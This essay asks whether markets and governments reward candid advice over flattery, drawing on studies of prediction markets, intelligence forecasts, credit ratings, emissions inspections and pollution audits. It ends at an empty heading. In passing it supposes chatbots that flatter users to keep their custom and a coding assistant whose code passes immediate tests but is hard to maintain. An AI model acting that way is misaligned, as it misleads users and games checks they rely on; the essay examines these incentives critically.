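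In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on an event. If a contract pays $1 when a project finishes on time and trades at 40 cents, the price implies about a 40% chance of that happening. A company that runs one for its employees pays them to say what they believe, even if their bosses hope otherwise. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials. The paper's 2013 version names the third company as Koch Industries and describes how each market worked.

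| Company | Main subjects | Who could trade | Reward | Average trades per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | All employees | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | 48 |
| Ford | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | Staff with relevant expertise | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | 10 |
| Koch | Commodity prices, the economy and politics | 58 invited employees | Recognition for the best traders | 220 |

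Ford offers the best comparison, because it already employed experts to forecast sales. Over 13 weeks and six vehicle lines, the mean squared error of Ford's prediction market was 25% lower than theirs, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. With so few forecasts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. The markets at Google and Koch also beat expert opinion, but the experts there were employees who had helped set the ranges for the contracts and may not have put much effort into it.

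Google's prediction markets were too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. People who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success and earned lower returns. Other well-informed employees bet against them, which made prices more accurate. Some of the optimism came from mood, since prices of contracts on good outcomes rose three to four percentage points when Google's share price rose 2%. These biases faded over about two years as traders gained experience and the worst traders dropped out. Ford's market on new features did much worse, badly overrating ideas that its staff felt lukewarm about, but it ran in that form for only about two weeks.

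The markets sometimes influenced decisions. Google had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project for six quarters in a row, and employees trading on the goal had expected the failures. At a company meeting, an executive joked, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Management then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter.

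Despite such results, few companies run prediction markets. According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), Robin Hanson, who helped to develop the idea, replied to praise for the study by pointing out that the companies in it had discontinued their markets. Hanson argues that companies avoid the markets because they embarrass managers. A manager whose project misses its deadline would like to say that nobody could have seen the delay coming, but can't if the market had publicly priced meeting the deadline at 20 cents in the dollar. On this account, fear of blame makes managers avoid honest forecasts, whereas Carl Shulman expects it to lead officials to consult AI advisers known for honesty.

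Cost and low relevance are simpler explanations. A market takes up employees' time, needs enough traders to work, and can't cover secret projects. Many of Koch's questions, such as the future price of oil, already had answers in public markets. But cost seems a weak reason in the case of Ford's sales. Companies hold spare stock roughly in proportion to the errors in their sales forecasts. Suppose a carmaker keeps 10,000 spare cars worth $30,000 each, and holding them costs 8% of their value a year. Reducing the forecast error by 13% would save about $3 million a year, far more than the cost of a few gift certificates and some staff time.

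Embarrassment alone would lead companies to drop markets about their own deadlines and keep those about outside events. Koch's markets were almost entirely about outside events, and they did last about five years. But if Hanson's remark is right, Koch dropped them too, so low relevance probably played a part. Three companies are too few to show how much each reason mattered.

AI forecasts could help to separate these explanations, because they need no crowd of traders, cost little, and can be made without revealing a secret project. If cost was the main obstacle, companies should soon attach AI forecasts to their project plans and check them afterwards. If it was embarrassment, managers will ask for the forecasts privately and leave them out of board papers. Private use could still improve many decisions, but the company would have no record with which to tell a candid adviser from a flattering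 one.

### How fast better firms displace worse ones

Candid advice may make a company more profitable, but not by enough for it to outlast its rivals. In 2008 Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied American plants that made simple products such as ice, concrete and white bread, for which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Survival depended on profit, which depended on both a plant's efficiency and the demand for its products. Demand mattered more, which fits Winter's point that competition acts on the whole firm, so other strengths can make up for poor advice.

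Their study also shows why researchers can easily misjudge which firms are doing better. Efficient plants and new plants tended to charge lower prices, so both looked less productive than they were when productivity was measured by revenue. If candid advice leads a firm to cut its costs and pass the savings on to customers, its accounts may show little sign of the improvement, though it may gain sales.

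The Japanese forecasts allow a rough estimate of the speed of selection. Suppose two firms reinvest all their profits, and one earns 10% a year on its capital. The other misjudges national growth by an extra percentage point every year and so earns 8% less, or 9.2%. The better forecaster needs about 95 years to become twice as large as the other. If their errors always differ by only 0.05 points, like those of firms 50 years apart in age, it needs about 1,900 years. An adviser that improved most major decisions would be worth much more than a better forecast of national growth. But even if candour raised a firm's return on capital from 10% to 12.5%, the firm would take 31 years to become twice as large as a rival still earning 10%.

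Outside money can shorten these times, because investors give more to companies that earn more. New firms can also bring in better practices without waiting for old ones to shrink. In a study of firms' forecast errors and how firms learn from them, Chen, Senga and colleagues (2022) found that entry and exit contributed prominently to large productivity gains. If new companies built their routines around candid AI from the start, candour could spread faster than it would through the growth of existing firms alone.

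Competition can also improve firms without replacing them. In a 2007 study of 732 manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain, Bloom and Van Reenen found that well-managed firms were more productive and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that handed control to the eldest son. This comparison can't show how much of the effect of competition comes from bad firms failing and how much from the rest trying harder.

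English public hospitals come closer to separating them, because the government controls which ones open and close. Governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a tight election, so those places have more of them for reasons unrelated to management quality. Using this difference, Bloom, Propper and colleagues estimated in 2015 that one more rival nearby improved a hospital's management by 0.4 standard deviations. Since these hospitals rarely close, most of the gain must have come from managers doing better under pressure. A company under similar pressure might start listening to candid advice well before any of its competitors failed.

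Norms among staff seem to respond to competition too. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele reported in 2018 that people in more competitive industries trusted others more, and that trust rose when workers moved into such industries or when competition increased in their state. In a laboratory experiment, putting people into groups that faced stronger competition also raised trust. They see these results as support for cultural group selection. But the trust of individual workers changed when they switched industries, which suggests that they were learning local norms, however those norms became common.

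Trust may make people more willing to criticize a plan, or less willing because they don't want to spoil a pleasant working relationship. Records from hotlines where employees report problems could help show which effect is stronger. Researchers could compare how often employees used these hotlines before and after competition in their industry rose suddenly, for example because of a tariff cut. If reports rose while lawsuits fell, competition probably made the companies more open.

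## Records of government agencies: do accurate agencies survive and grow?

A company that misreads its market can run out of money, but a government agency that misreads the world suffers only if a minister or legislator decides it should, and they rarely close it. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that 148 of the 175 US federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed 50 years later. Even if only inaccurate agencies had died, accurate ones would need about 1,300 years to grow from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths, by the same calculation as for the New Guinea clans.

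David Lewis found in 2002 that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had closed by 1997. But an agency's risk of closure rose when opponents of its founders took power, which has little to do with its accuracy. Budgets and legal authority change more often than agencies close, so an accurate agency is more likely to be rewarded with a larger budget or more authority than with survival.

### A Canadian agency that kept score

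A government has to measure accuracy to reward it. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines a rare agency that did measure it. From 2005 to 2011, 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat attached numbers to their predictions, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". Experts outside the division then recorded what had happened.

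Of 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, 94% pointed the right way. The average squared error was 0.074 (half the Brier score as the forecasting tournament calculated it), while someone who always stated the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.24. The analysts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. When they said 75%, they would usually have done better to say 90%. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with the formula:

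*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

Here *f* is the original probability, *t* is the corrected one, and *a* sets how far the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. With *a* at 2.2, the gap between stated and actual frequencies fell to about four points.

The analysts were more cautious about questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this is because analysts must defend their judgments to several sceptical audiences. This caution is the opposite of the overconfidence that flattery encourages, but it also keeps information from the reader.

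The record may slightly overstate the agency's accuracy. Analysts wrote their own predictions, so the questions may have been easier than those in a tournament, and Alan Barnes was the division's director. But the results held up when the researchers counted forecasts with vague wording or ambiguous outcomes as coin tosses or partial successes. Researchers at MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, also found reasonable calibration in ten intelligence products, including the main judgments of two national estimates.

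Any reward for this accuracy is harder to find. The finished reports never included the numbers, so the officials who read the reports couldn't have checked the agency's record. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations still don't track their accuracy, and that forecasts lose much of their value when readers guess what the verbal terms mean. Mandel observes in *Policy Options* that governments hold intelligence agencies to account mainly for following good procedures, not for being right.

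Procedures are a poor substitute if nobody knows whether they work. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that influential insiders shaped the usual rules of good analysis without testing them, and that some rules may make analysis worse. Even compliance is hard to judge. When 15 people in *Better Together* rated 64 practice reports against the official US standards, individual ratings were unreliable, and only groups of at least three raters produced consistent results.

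### Crowd forecasts that hardly anyone cited

Prediction markets gave American intelligence agencies a chance to judge analysis by outcomes. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency announced a public market for bets on political events and cancelled it a day later. In 2010 intelligence officials started the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network, where traders used points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. Its funding ran out in 2020.

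Whether the market was more accurate than ordinary analysis is disputed. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) posted 99 predictions from 41 highly regarded reports as questions on the market. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the numbers they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to the outcome than those estimates.

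Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the readers had just given their own forecasts, which probably influenced how they read the reports. Readers who forecast badly themselves also inferred the worst forecasts from the reports. The readers' own forecasts had an average squared error of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, but the forecasts they inferred from the reports had an error of 0.252. The comparison may therefore have measured how hard the reports are to translate into numbers. That would still be a problem for policymakers, who have to read the same prose. Mandel proposes giving identical questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way.

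Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals why the agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts:

| Obstacle | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Opaque methods | 8% |

One person said middle managers would fear the market "because it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another called it disruptive because it gave a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's. The market also had no permanent operator. The National Intelligence Council took it over, then returned it to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency said running a finished system wasn't its job.

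The lack of interest was sometimes rational. One interviewee said few important decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The clinic chain, for example, should refuse its plan at either figure. Others complained that forecasters picked questions they could score easily instead of ones officials needed answered. These opinions come from a small group whom the researchers found largely through forecasting projects. Officials who had never heard of the market might give other reasons.

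Later American efforts outside the agencies have fared no better. A public forecasting programme moved from Georgetown University to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, a research organization that advises the government. It gathered 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions before it closed, and its scores are archived. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, had named it as a possible host for a new government programme. The memo blamed earlier failures largely on internal politics. In May 2026, RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) still recommended forecasting as an addition to existing techniques.

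The British version has lasted longer. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate the chances of events such as China invading Taiwan by a given date. The government launched the site, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. By 2023 the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office responsible for the quality of analysis across government, was running it and comparing its forecasts with the American programme's. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was seeking a supplier of crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions". Having a permanent office to run it may explain why the British programme survived when the American market didn't, though its survival doesn't show that ministers act on the forecasts.

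AI forecasts would not need a crowd, but few of the American officials thought that difficulty of use was the obstacle. An AI adviser might help more by answering the question a minister actually asks and giving its reasons, but it would not reassure a manager who doesn't want a record of past mistakes.

### How the Iraq assessments went wrong

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors later found only abandoned munitions from before 1991. Several official inquiries examined the mistake.

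The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that most of the main judgments in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs overstated the intelligence or lacked support in it. It also found that analysts had based new judgments on earlier ones without including the earlier uncertainty. A conclusion that depends on three independent steps, each 80% likely, is only 51% likely, but it looks much more certain if analysts treat each previous step as settled.

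Barnes, who led the Canadian division at the time, writes in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success* that American analysts also took the lack of evidence of weapons programmes as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well, while Canadian analysts allowed that the programmes might not be active. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme exists, and the chance of finding no convincing signs is 40% if it does and 95% if it doesn't. Finding none should lower the estimate to 30%. An analyst who assumes that concealment always works would stay at about 51%, and further fruitless searches wouldn't lower the estimate.

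The inquiries mostly rejected the charge that politicians had ordered analysts to change their conclusions. The Senate committee found no evidence of this, though several Democratic members disagreed. A presidential commission in 2005 also found none, but added that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 found no deliberate distortion but criticized a public dossier for leaving out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. The Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the prime minister's office had not improperly influenced the dossier's text, but that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

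Barnes gives political pressure a larger role. According to paNOW's *Canadian intelligence assessments of Saddam's Iraq got it right, new paper says* (2020), allied analysts privately expressed doubts to their Canadian counterparts, their written reports were firmer but still qualified, and their governments' public statements had no qualifications. Heazle, a professor of international relations, goes further and argues that the war resulted from a failure of policy, not intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) treated policymakers' use of raw intelligence, which bypassed the analysts, as a warning sign.

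These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, employees have reason to shade their reports toward what they think the boss believes, even though she never asks them to lie. An inquiry that looks for orders, or for analysts who admit they gave in, would miss this pressure.

Canada is a useful comparison because it had access to largely the same intelligence, and its government wasn't trying to build a case for war. Its main assessment, in August 2002, found no convincing signs that Iraq had revived its nuclear or chemical programmes. But Canada's defence analysts also had long experience of weapons inspections in Iraq, and Barnes, who helped write the Canadian assessments, is not a neutral judge. Canada's security service, however, leaned toward the American view, and Barnes thinks this was probably to protect its close links with American agencies.

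Some American agencies also got part of it right. President Bush cited Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) reports that the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy had judged the tubes unsuited to enriching uranium. Dissent was therefore possible in Washington, but the climate there made it easy to ignore.

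### What happened to the agencies afterwards

The agencies that were wrong about Iraq's weapons did not shrink. The US national intelligence budget rose from $43.5 billion in 2007 to $54.6 billion in 2011. George Tenet resigned as CIA director in 2004 and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. John Scarlett, who had overseen the drafting of Britain's weapons dossier, became head of MI6 the same year. In Australia, a parliamentary committee found that defence analysts had been more sceptical than the Office of National Assessments, which advised the prime minister. A review then recommended doubling the office's budget, and the government agreed.

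Legislators may have had good reason to spend more. An agency that fails may need more resources, and terrorism would have raised intelligence budgets in any case. The CIA did lose authority, because Congress put a new Director of National Intelligence above it. Congress and the new office also introduced common standards of analysis and an ombudsman to monitor them. The failures led to reform, but the agencies that had failed also received more money as a result.

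Canadian analysts gained much less from being accurate about Iraq. Officials had marked their assessments for Canadian eyes only, to avoid embarrassing their allies. When a new intelligence coordinator asked to see them in 2003, he made clear there was to be no "triumphalism". The United States cut the intelligence on Iraq that it sent to Canada because Canada had refused to join the war, then reversed the cut some months later when the flaws in its own assessments became plain. The Canadian assessments may not have changed the country's decision on the war. Sayle (2010), in *"But he has nothing on at all!" Canada and the Iraq War*, argues that such advice only reinforced the prime minister's initial opposition.

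The State Department's intelligence bureau earned respect for its dissent, but Hess (2006) reported in *State Intel Too Independent* that some of its defenders feared a reorganization would be used to purge it. She also recalls that the bureau had been wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, by one account more wrong than any other agency. A legislator who rewarded agencies for a single famous success could easily reward one that had just been lucky.

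### Institutions that supply unwelcome numbers

Finance ministries tend to make budget forecasts that are too optimistic, even though the forecasts can be checked within a year or two. The economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of national income one year ahead and by 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger in booms. It was also larger in euro countries, because governments there could appear to comply with a limit on deficits by forecasting growth that would eliminate the deficit.

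Chile was Frankel's exception. From 2000 its government committed to a target for the budget balance, adjusted for the state of the economy and the price of copper, the country's main export. Independent panels of experts, not politicians, estimated the economy's trend and the long-run copper price. Chile's forecasts were not too optimistic even in the boom of the mid-2000s, so it saved much of the boom's revenue and could spend it in the recession of 2009.

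Voters disliked the saving at first, and the president, Michelle Bachelet, had low approval ratings in 2008. After the recession arrived, the results of the saving raised her ratings to record levels. Her coalition still lost the next election, in which the constitution barred her from running.

Many countries have since set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that make or check official forecasts. Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in 2013 that forecasts in the euro area were less biased where an independent institution provided them. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reported in 2019 that countries with fiscal councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Governments that already wanted honest forecasts may have been more willing to create a council, so these comparisons probably overstate the councils' effect. Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and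 Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has overestimated productivity growth for most of its existence.

What happens to a fiscal council depends on whom it angers and who else follows its work. Hungary's parliament removed the funding for its council's staff in late 2010, after the council had criticized the government's plans. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from its fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Government bond prices fell sharply within days, partly because pension funds had to sell, and the prime minister resigned the next month. A British law passed in 2024 requires an independent forecast for major tax and spending plans. The Office gained authority because investors wanted its forecasts and could punish the government immediately.

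In 2025 several American officials lost their posts after their agencies produced unwelcome findings. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of a weak jobs report, alleging without evidence that the figures were rigged. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his job two months after the agency's early assessment that air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months. The acting head of the National Intelligence Council was removed after the council contradicted the administration's account of a Venezuelan gang. The administration cited a loss of confidence in the second case and political bias in the third, so the motives are disputed. Whatever the motives, the dismissals can make the remaining officials more careful about what they report.

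The same superiors now choose AI advisers. An executive order of July 2025 requires US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and politically neutral. Its wording favours candour, but a supplier could lose a contract for answers that the administration considers biased, which gives it a reason to avoid unwelcome answers even when they are right. The order also focuses on political slant, and a model could pass any test of neutrality and still tell an official that a weak plan is excellent.

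### War as the harshest test

War can destroy a government that acts on bad advice, and some political scientists think this favors regimes whose leaders hear the truth. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam examined wars from 1816 to 1987. Democracies won 93% of the wars they started, compared with about 60% for dictatorships. When attacked, democracies won 63% and dictatorships 34%. Reiter and Stam argue that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters punish defeat and open debate exposes bad plans. They also argue that democratic soldiers show more initiative.

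Michael Desch replied in 2002 that many of the democratic victories were poor tests, because the democracy was far stronger than its opponent or fought in a coalition with dictatorships. When Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in 2009, including draws and separating the states that began each war from those that joined later, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also pointed to Vietnam, where President Johnson escalated despite doubts about winning, partly because he feared the political cost at home of withdrawing. In 2003 American forces defeated the Iraqi army within weeks although the case for war was wrong, so a much stronger state can win even when it acts on bad information.

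Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) has better evidence on how candour affects fighting, because it compares performance within the same army. Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, limit training, centralize command and stop units from sharing information. Saddam Hussein ran Iraq's army this way for the first years of its war with Iran, and it fought badly. After serious defeats in 1986, he loosened these controls in part of the army, and that part won a series of battles in 1988. Talmadge finds similar contrasts within the South Vietnamese army, whose divisions fought the same enemy with very different skill.

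By 1988 Iraq also had many more tanks than Iran, used chemical weapons on a large scale and faced an exhausted opponent, so better practices explain only part of its success. Because those practices changed together, it is impossible to say how much honest reporting contributed compared with training or promotion on merit.

War is also a weak filter for most states. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 states that ceased to exist between 1816 and 2000, but conquest has almost never ended one since 1945. A ruler faces more danger from his own officers than from conquest. Saddam had again weakened his army with controls meant to protect himself. It fought badly and lost the war over Kuwait in 1991, but the same controls helped him stay in power for another 12 years.

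An AI adviser might ease this conflict, since a ruler could let it tell him the truth without giving any general more power. But the AI would depend on reports from the front, and officers who expect punishment for bad news would falsify those too.

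## Natural experiments in markets for human advice

In a few markets for human judgment, researchers can compare advisers' answers with the truth and see how those answers changed when competition or payment changed. Credit raters and vehicle inspectors seem to have become more lenient when they faced more competitors, but stock analysts became more biased when they faced fewer.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

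A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Investors, who use the rating for free, want it to be accurate, while the company wants it to be high.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. A third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers from 1997, and its share of ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth that year to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this variation to study the effects of competition. Where Fitch gained more market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained bond yields and predicted defaults less well. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times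 as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

Accounting ratios predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that defaults were not harder to predict there. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation because it expects future profits, and that a rival weakens this incentive by reducing those profits. Defaults are rare and can come years after a rating, so investors are slow to notice a decline in accuracy.

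The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. A Japanese case supports the original finding. According to a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2023), S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere after American regulators recognized a Japanese rival, which weakened S&P's market power in Japan.

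The manager who wants to open four clinics is in much the same position as a company selling bonds. If the manager chooses the AI adviser and then shows its assessment to the board, the adviser has an incentive to please the manager, while the owners rely on its accuracy. The board could remove this incentive by choosing the adviser itself.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a fee that the state fixes at about $11 or $27. Repairs are worth far more to the garages, and owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, that is about one in a hundred of the cars that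 would otherwise have failed.

Several details point to cheating. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles didn't respond to nearby rivals. The effect was concentrated in cars from before the 2001 model year, which mechanics could more easily pass by erasing stored fault codes. It was close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

New garages responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did, but they started out stricter. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a new garage became more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five rivals nearby, and few garages had that many.

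The effect of competition was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses data from more than 15 million inspections of older cars. When a competitor entered, the emissions pass rate at existing companies rose from 90% to about 95%, so they rejected about half as many cars. They began easing their standards at least six months before the rival opened, apparently to gain a reputation for easy passes. The change was largest where the existing company had been the only one in its area, and further rivals added little. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors within driving distance.

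Barahona and colleagues also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered. That seems large for a change affecting one older car in 20, and they cite a Californian study in which repairs after failed tests had no measurable effect on air quality. The evidence on leniency is stronger. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) found the same pattern in 22.5 million Swedish inspections, although Sweden's rules were designed to prevent it.

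Drivers have little reason to want an accurate emissions test, because other people breathe most of the pollution. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may care more about the truth, but some of the harm from a flattering answer still falls on the other person. Many people also use chatbots for free, so developers compete for these users by offering answers they like, as garages with fixed fees compete by offering test results drivers like.

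Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single car inspection company, chosen by public tender. This would be a poor model for chatbots. Drivers must get inspections, but nobody has to consult a chatbot, so a monopolist could still gain by flattering people into using its chatbot more.

### Stock analysts who lost a rival

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast the earnings of listed companies. Investors want accurate forecasts, but the companies prefer optimistic ones and may reward them by giving banking business to the analyst's employer. The forecasts are too optimistic on average.

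*Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) studied 15 mergers of brokerage firms between 1980 and 2005. When both firms had an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm usually kept only one, for reasons unrelated to that company's prospects. The 948 affected stocks lost about one analyst each, and the remaining forecasts became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price. On a $100 share, the average forecast for a large company exceeded actual earnings by about $2.70, and the loss of one analyst added 15 cents to that gap. The effect was much stronger for companies with five or fewer analysts.

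Analysts at brokers uninvolved in the mergers became more optimistic too. Hong and Kacperczyk's explanation is that a company may be able to win over most of the analysts who follow it, but a single independent analyst who publishes bad news puts pressure on the others to report it. Their example is Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citibank was in serious trouble. Other analysts soon reported the same problems, and Whitney became famous enough to start an advisory business.

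### Why competition had opposite effects

Who pays the adviser seems to matter more than how many advisers there are. Egan-Jones, a small American rating agency, charges investors instead of the companies it rates. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering the same company. If Becker and Milbourn are also right, S&P's ratings became more accurate when a rival paid by investors arrived, after growth in a rival paid by borrowers had made them less accurate. But Egan-Jones may have chosen companies whose credit was already attracting attention, so S&P's ratings of them might have improved anyway.

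*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers also disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where other agencies tended to inflate ratings. Investors would hear about the problems anyway, so managers had less to gain by hiding them.

Credit ratings aren't necessarily accurate just because investors pay for them. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, was less accurate than S&P and at least as accurate as Fitch. Investors who already own a bond may also prefer a flattering rating. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the founder of Egan-Jones learned in at least three cases whether a client was betting for or against a company. Using advisers who are paid by different parties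 may therefore be safer than using only advisers who are paid by the same one.

The effect of competition also depends on who uses the advice and how soon they can tell whether it was accurate. Investors can compare analysts' forecasts of the same number and see the actual figure within a year. They may wait many years to learn whether a bond rating was too generous, and nobody traces a child's asthma to one car's emissions. Competition therefore improved advice most where rivals could expose errors to people who wanted to know about them, as the models of media slant predict.

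Conversations with an AI model are usually private, and people ask about different things, so one chatbot's candid answers rarely expose another's flattery. A company could make flattery easier to spot by asking AI models from several developers the same question about each major plan and showing the board all the answers.

### Auditors whom factories could not choose

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the factory normally hires and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors working under this arrangement underreported pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken all the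 measurements. Auditors reported that only 7% of their readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit. When independent engineers repeated the tests, 59% of the readings were above it.

Together with the state regulator, the researchers moved a random half of 473 factories to a different system for two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
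- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limit than the engineers found, compared with about five points more under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. The change in incentives therefore made the same firms more honest, so the result did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

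About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, and the reductions came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

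Duflo and colleagues introduced the main changes together, so they can't measure how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at factories outside the new system. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its ordinary audit rules.

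### Popular professors and persuasive financial advisers

Universities often use student ratings to judge professors. The US Air Force Academy offers an unusually good test of these ratings because it randomly assigns students to professors in required courses, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and then requires more advanced courses in the same subjects. Scott Carrell and James West (2010) followed more than 10,000 students there in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* Professors whose students scored well in the introductory course tended to receive better ratings, but their students did worse in the later courses. In calculus, less experienced professors produced better results at first and worse ones later. The differences were modest. One plausible explanation is that these professors taught narrowly for the first exam, but Carrell and West could not observe their teaching.

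Fast, objective feedback was not enough here because the first exam measured only part of what students needed. A coding assistant could similarly win customers by writing programs that pass today's tests but are hard to change next year, because customers can check in seconds only whether the code runs.

Financial advisers can flatter selectively, endorsing clients' choices only when those choices suit the advisers' business. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent people posing as clients to advisers in the Boston area. Some had portfolios that chased recent winners, and others had low-cost, well-diversified ones. The advisers encouraged the mistake of chasing winners, and they pushed expensive, actively managed funds even on clients who were already investing sensibly.

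Clients rarely find out what such advice costs them. Suppose a fund charges one percentage point a year more than an index fund, and luck alone makes their returns differ by about five points in a typical year. It would take 25 years for the total extra cost to exceed the typical effect of luck over the same period.

Some bad advice comes from honest error rather than a conflict of interest. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero (2021) found that Canadian financial advisers made the same mistakes with their own money as with their clients', and kept making them after they left the industry. Changing how advisers are paid does little to correct such errors. An AI model that learned from the same conventional wisdom could repeat it even if it had no tendency to flatter. If its developer earned commissions, the model might contradict users whenever they preferred a cheaper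 product, and a test that measured only agreement would miss this bias.

### Fox News after the 2020 election

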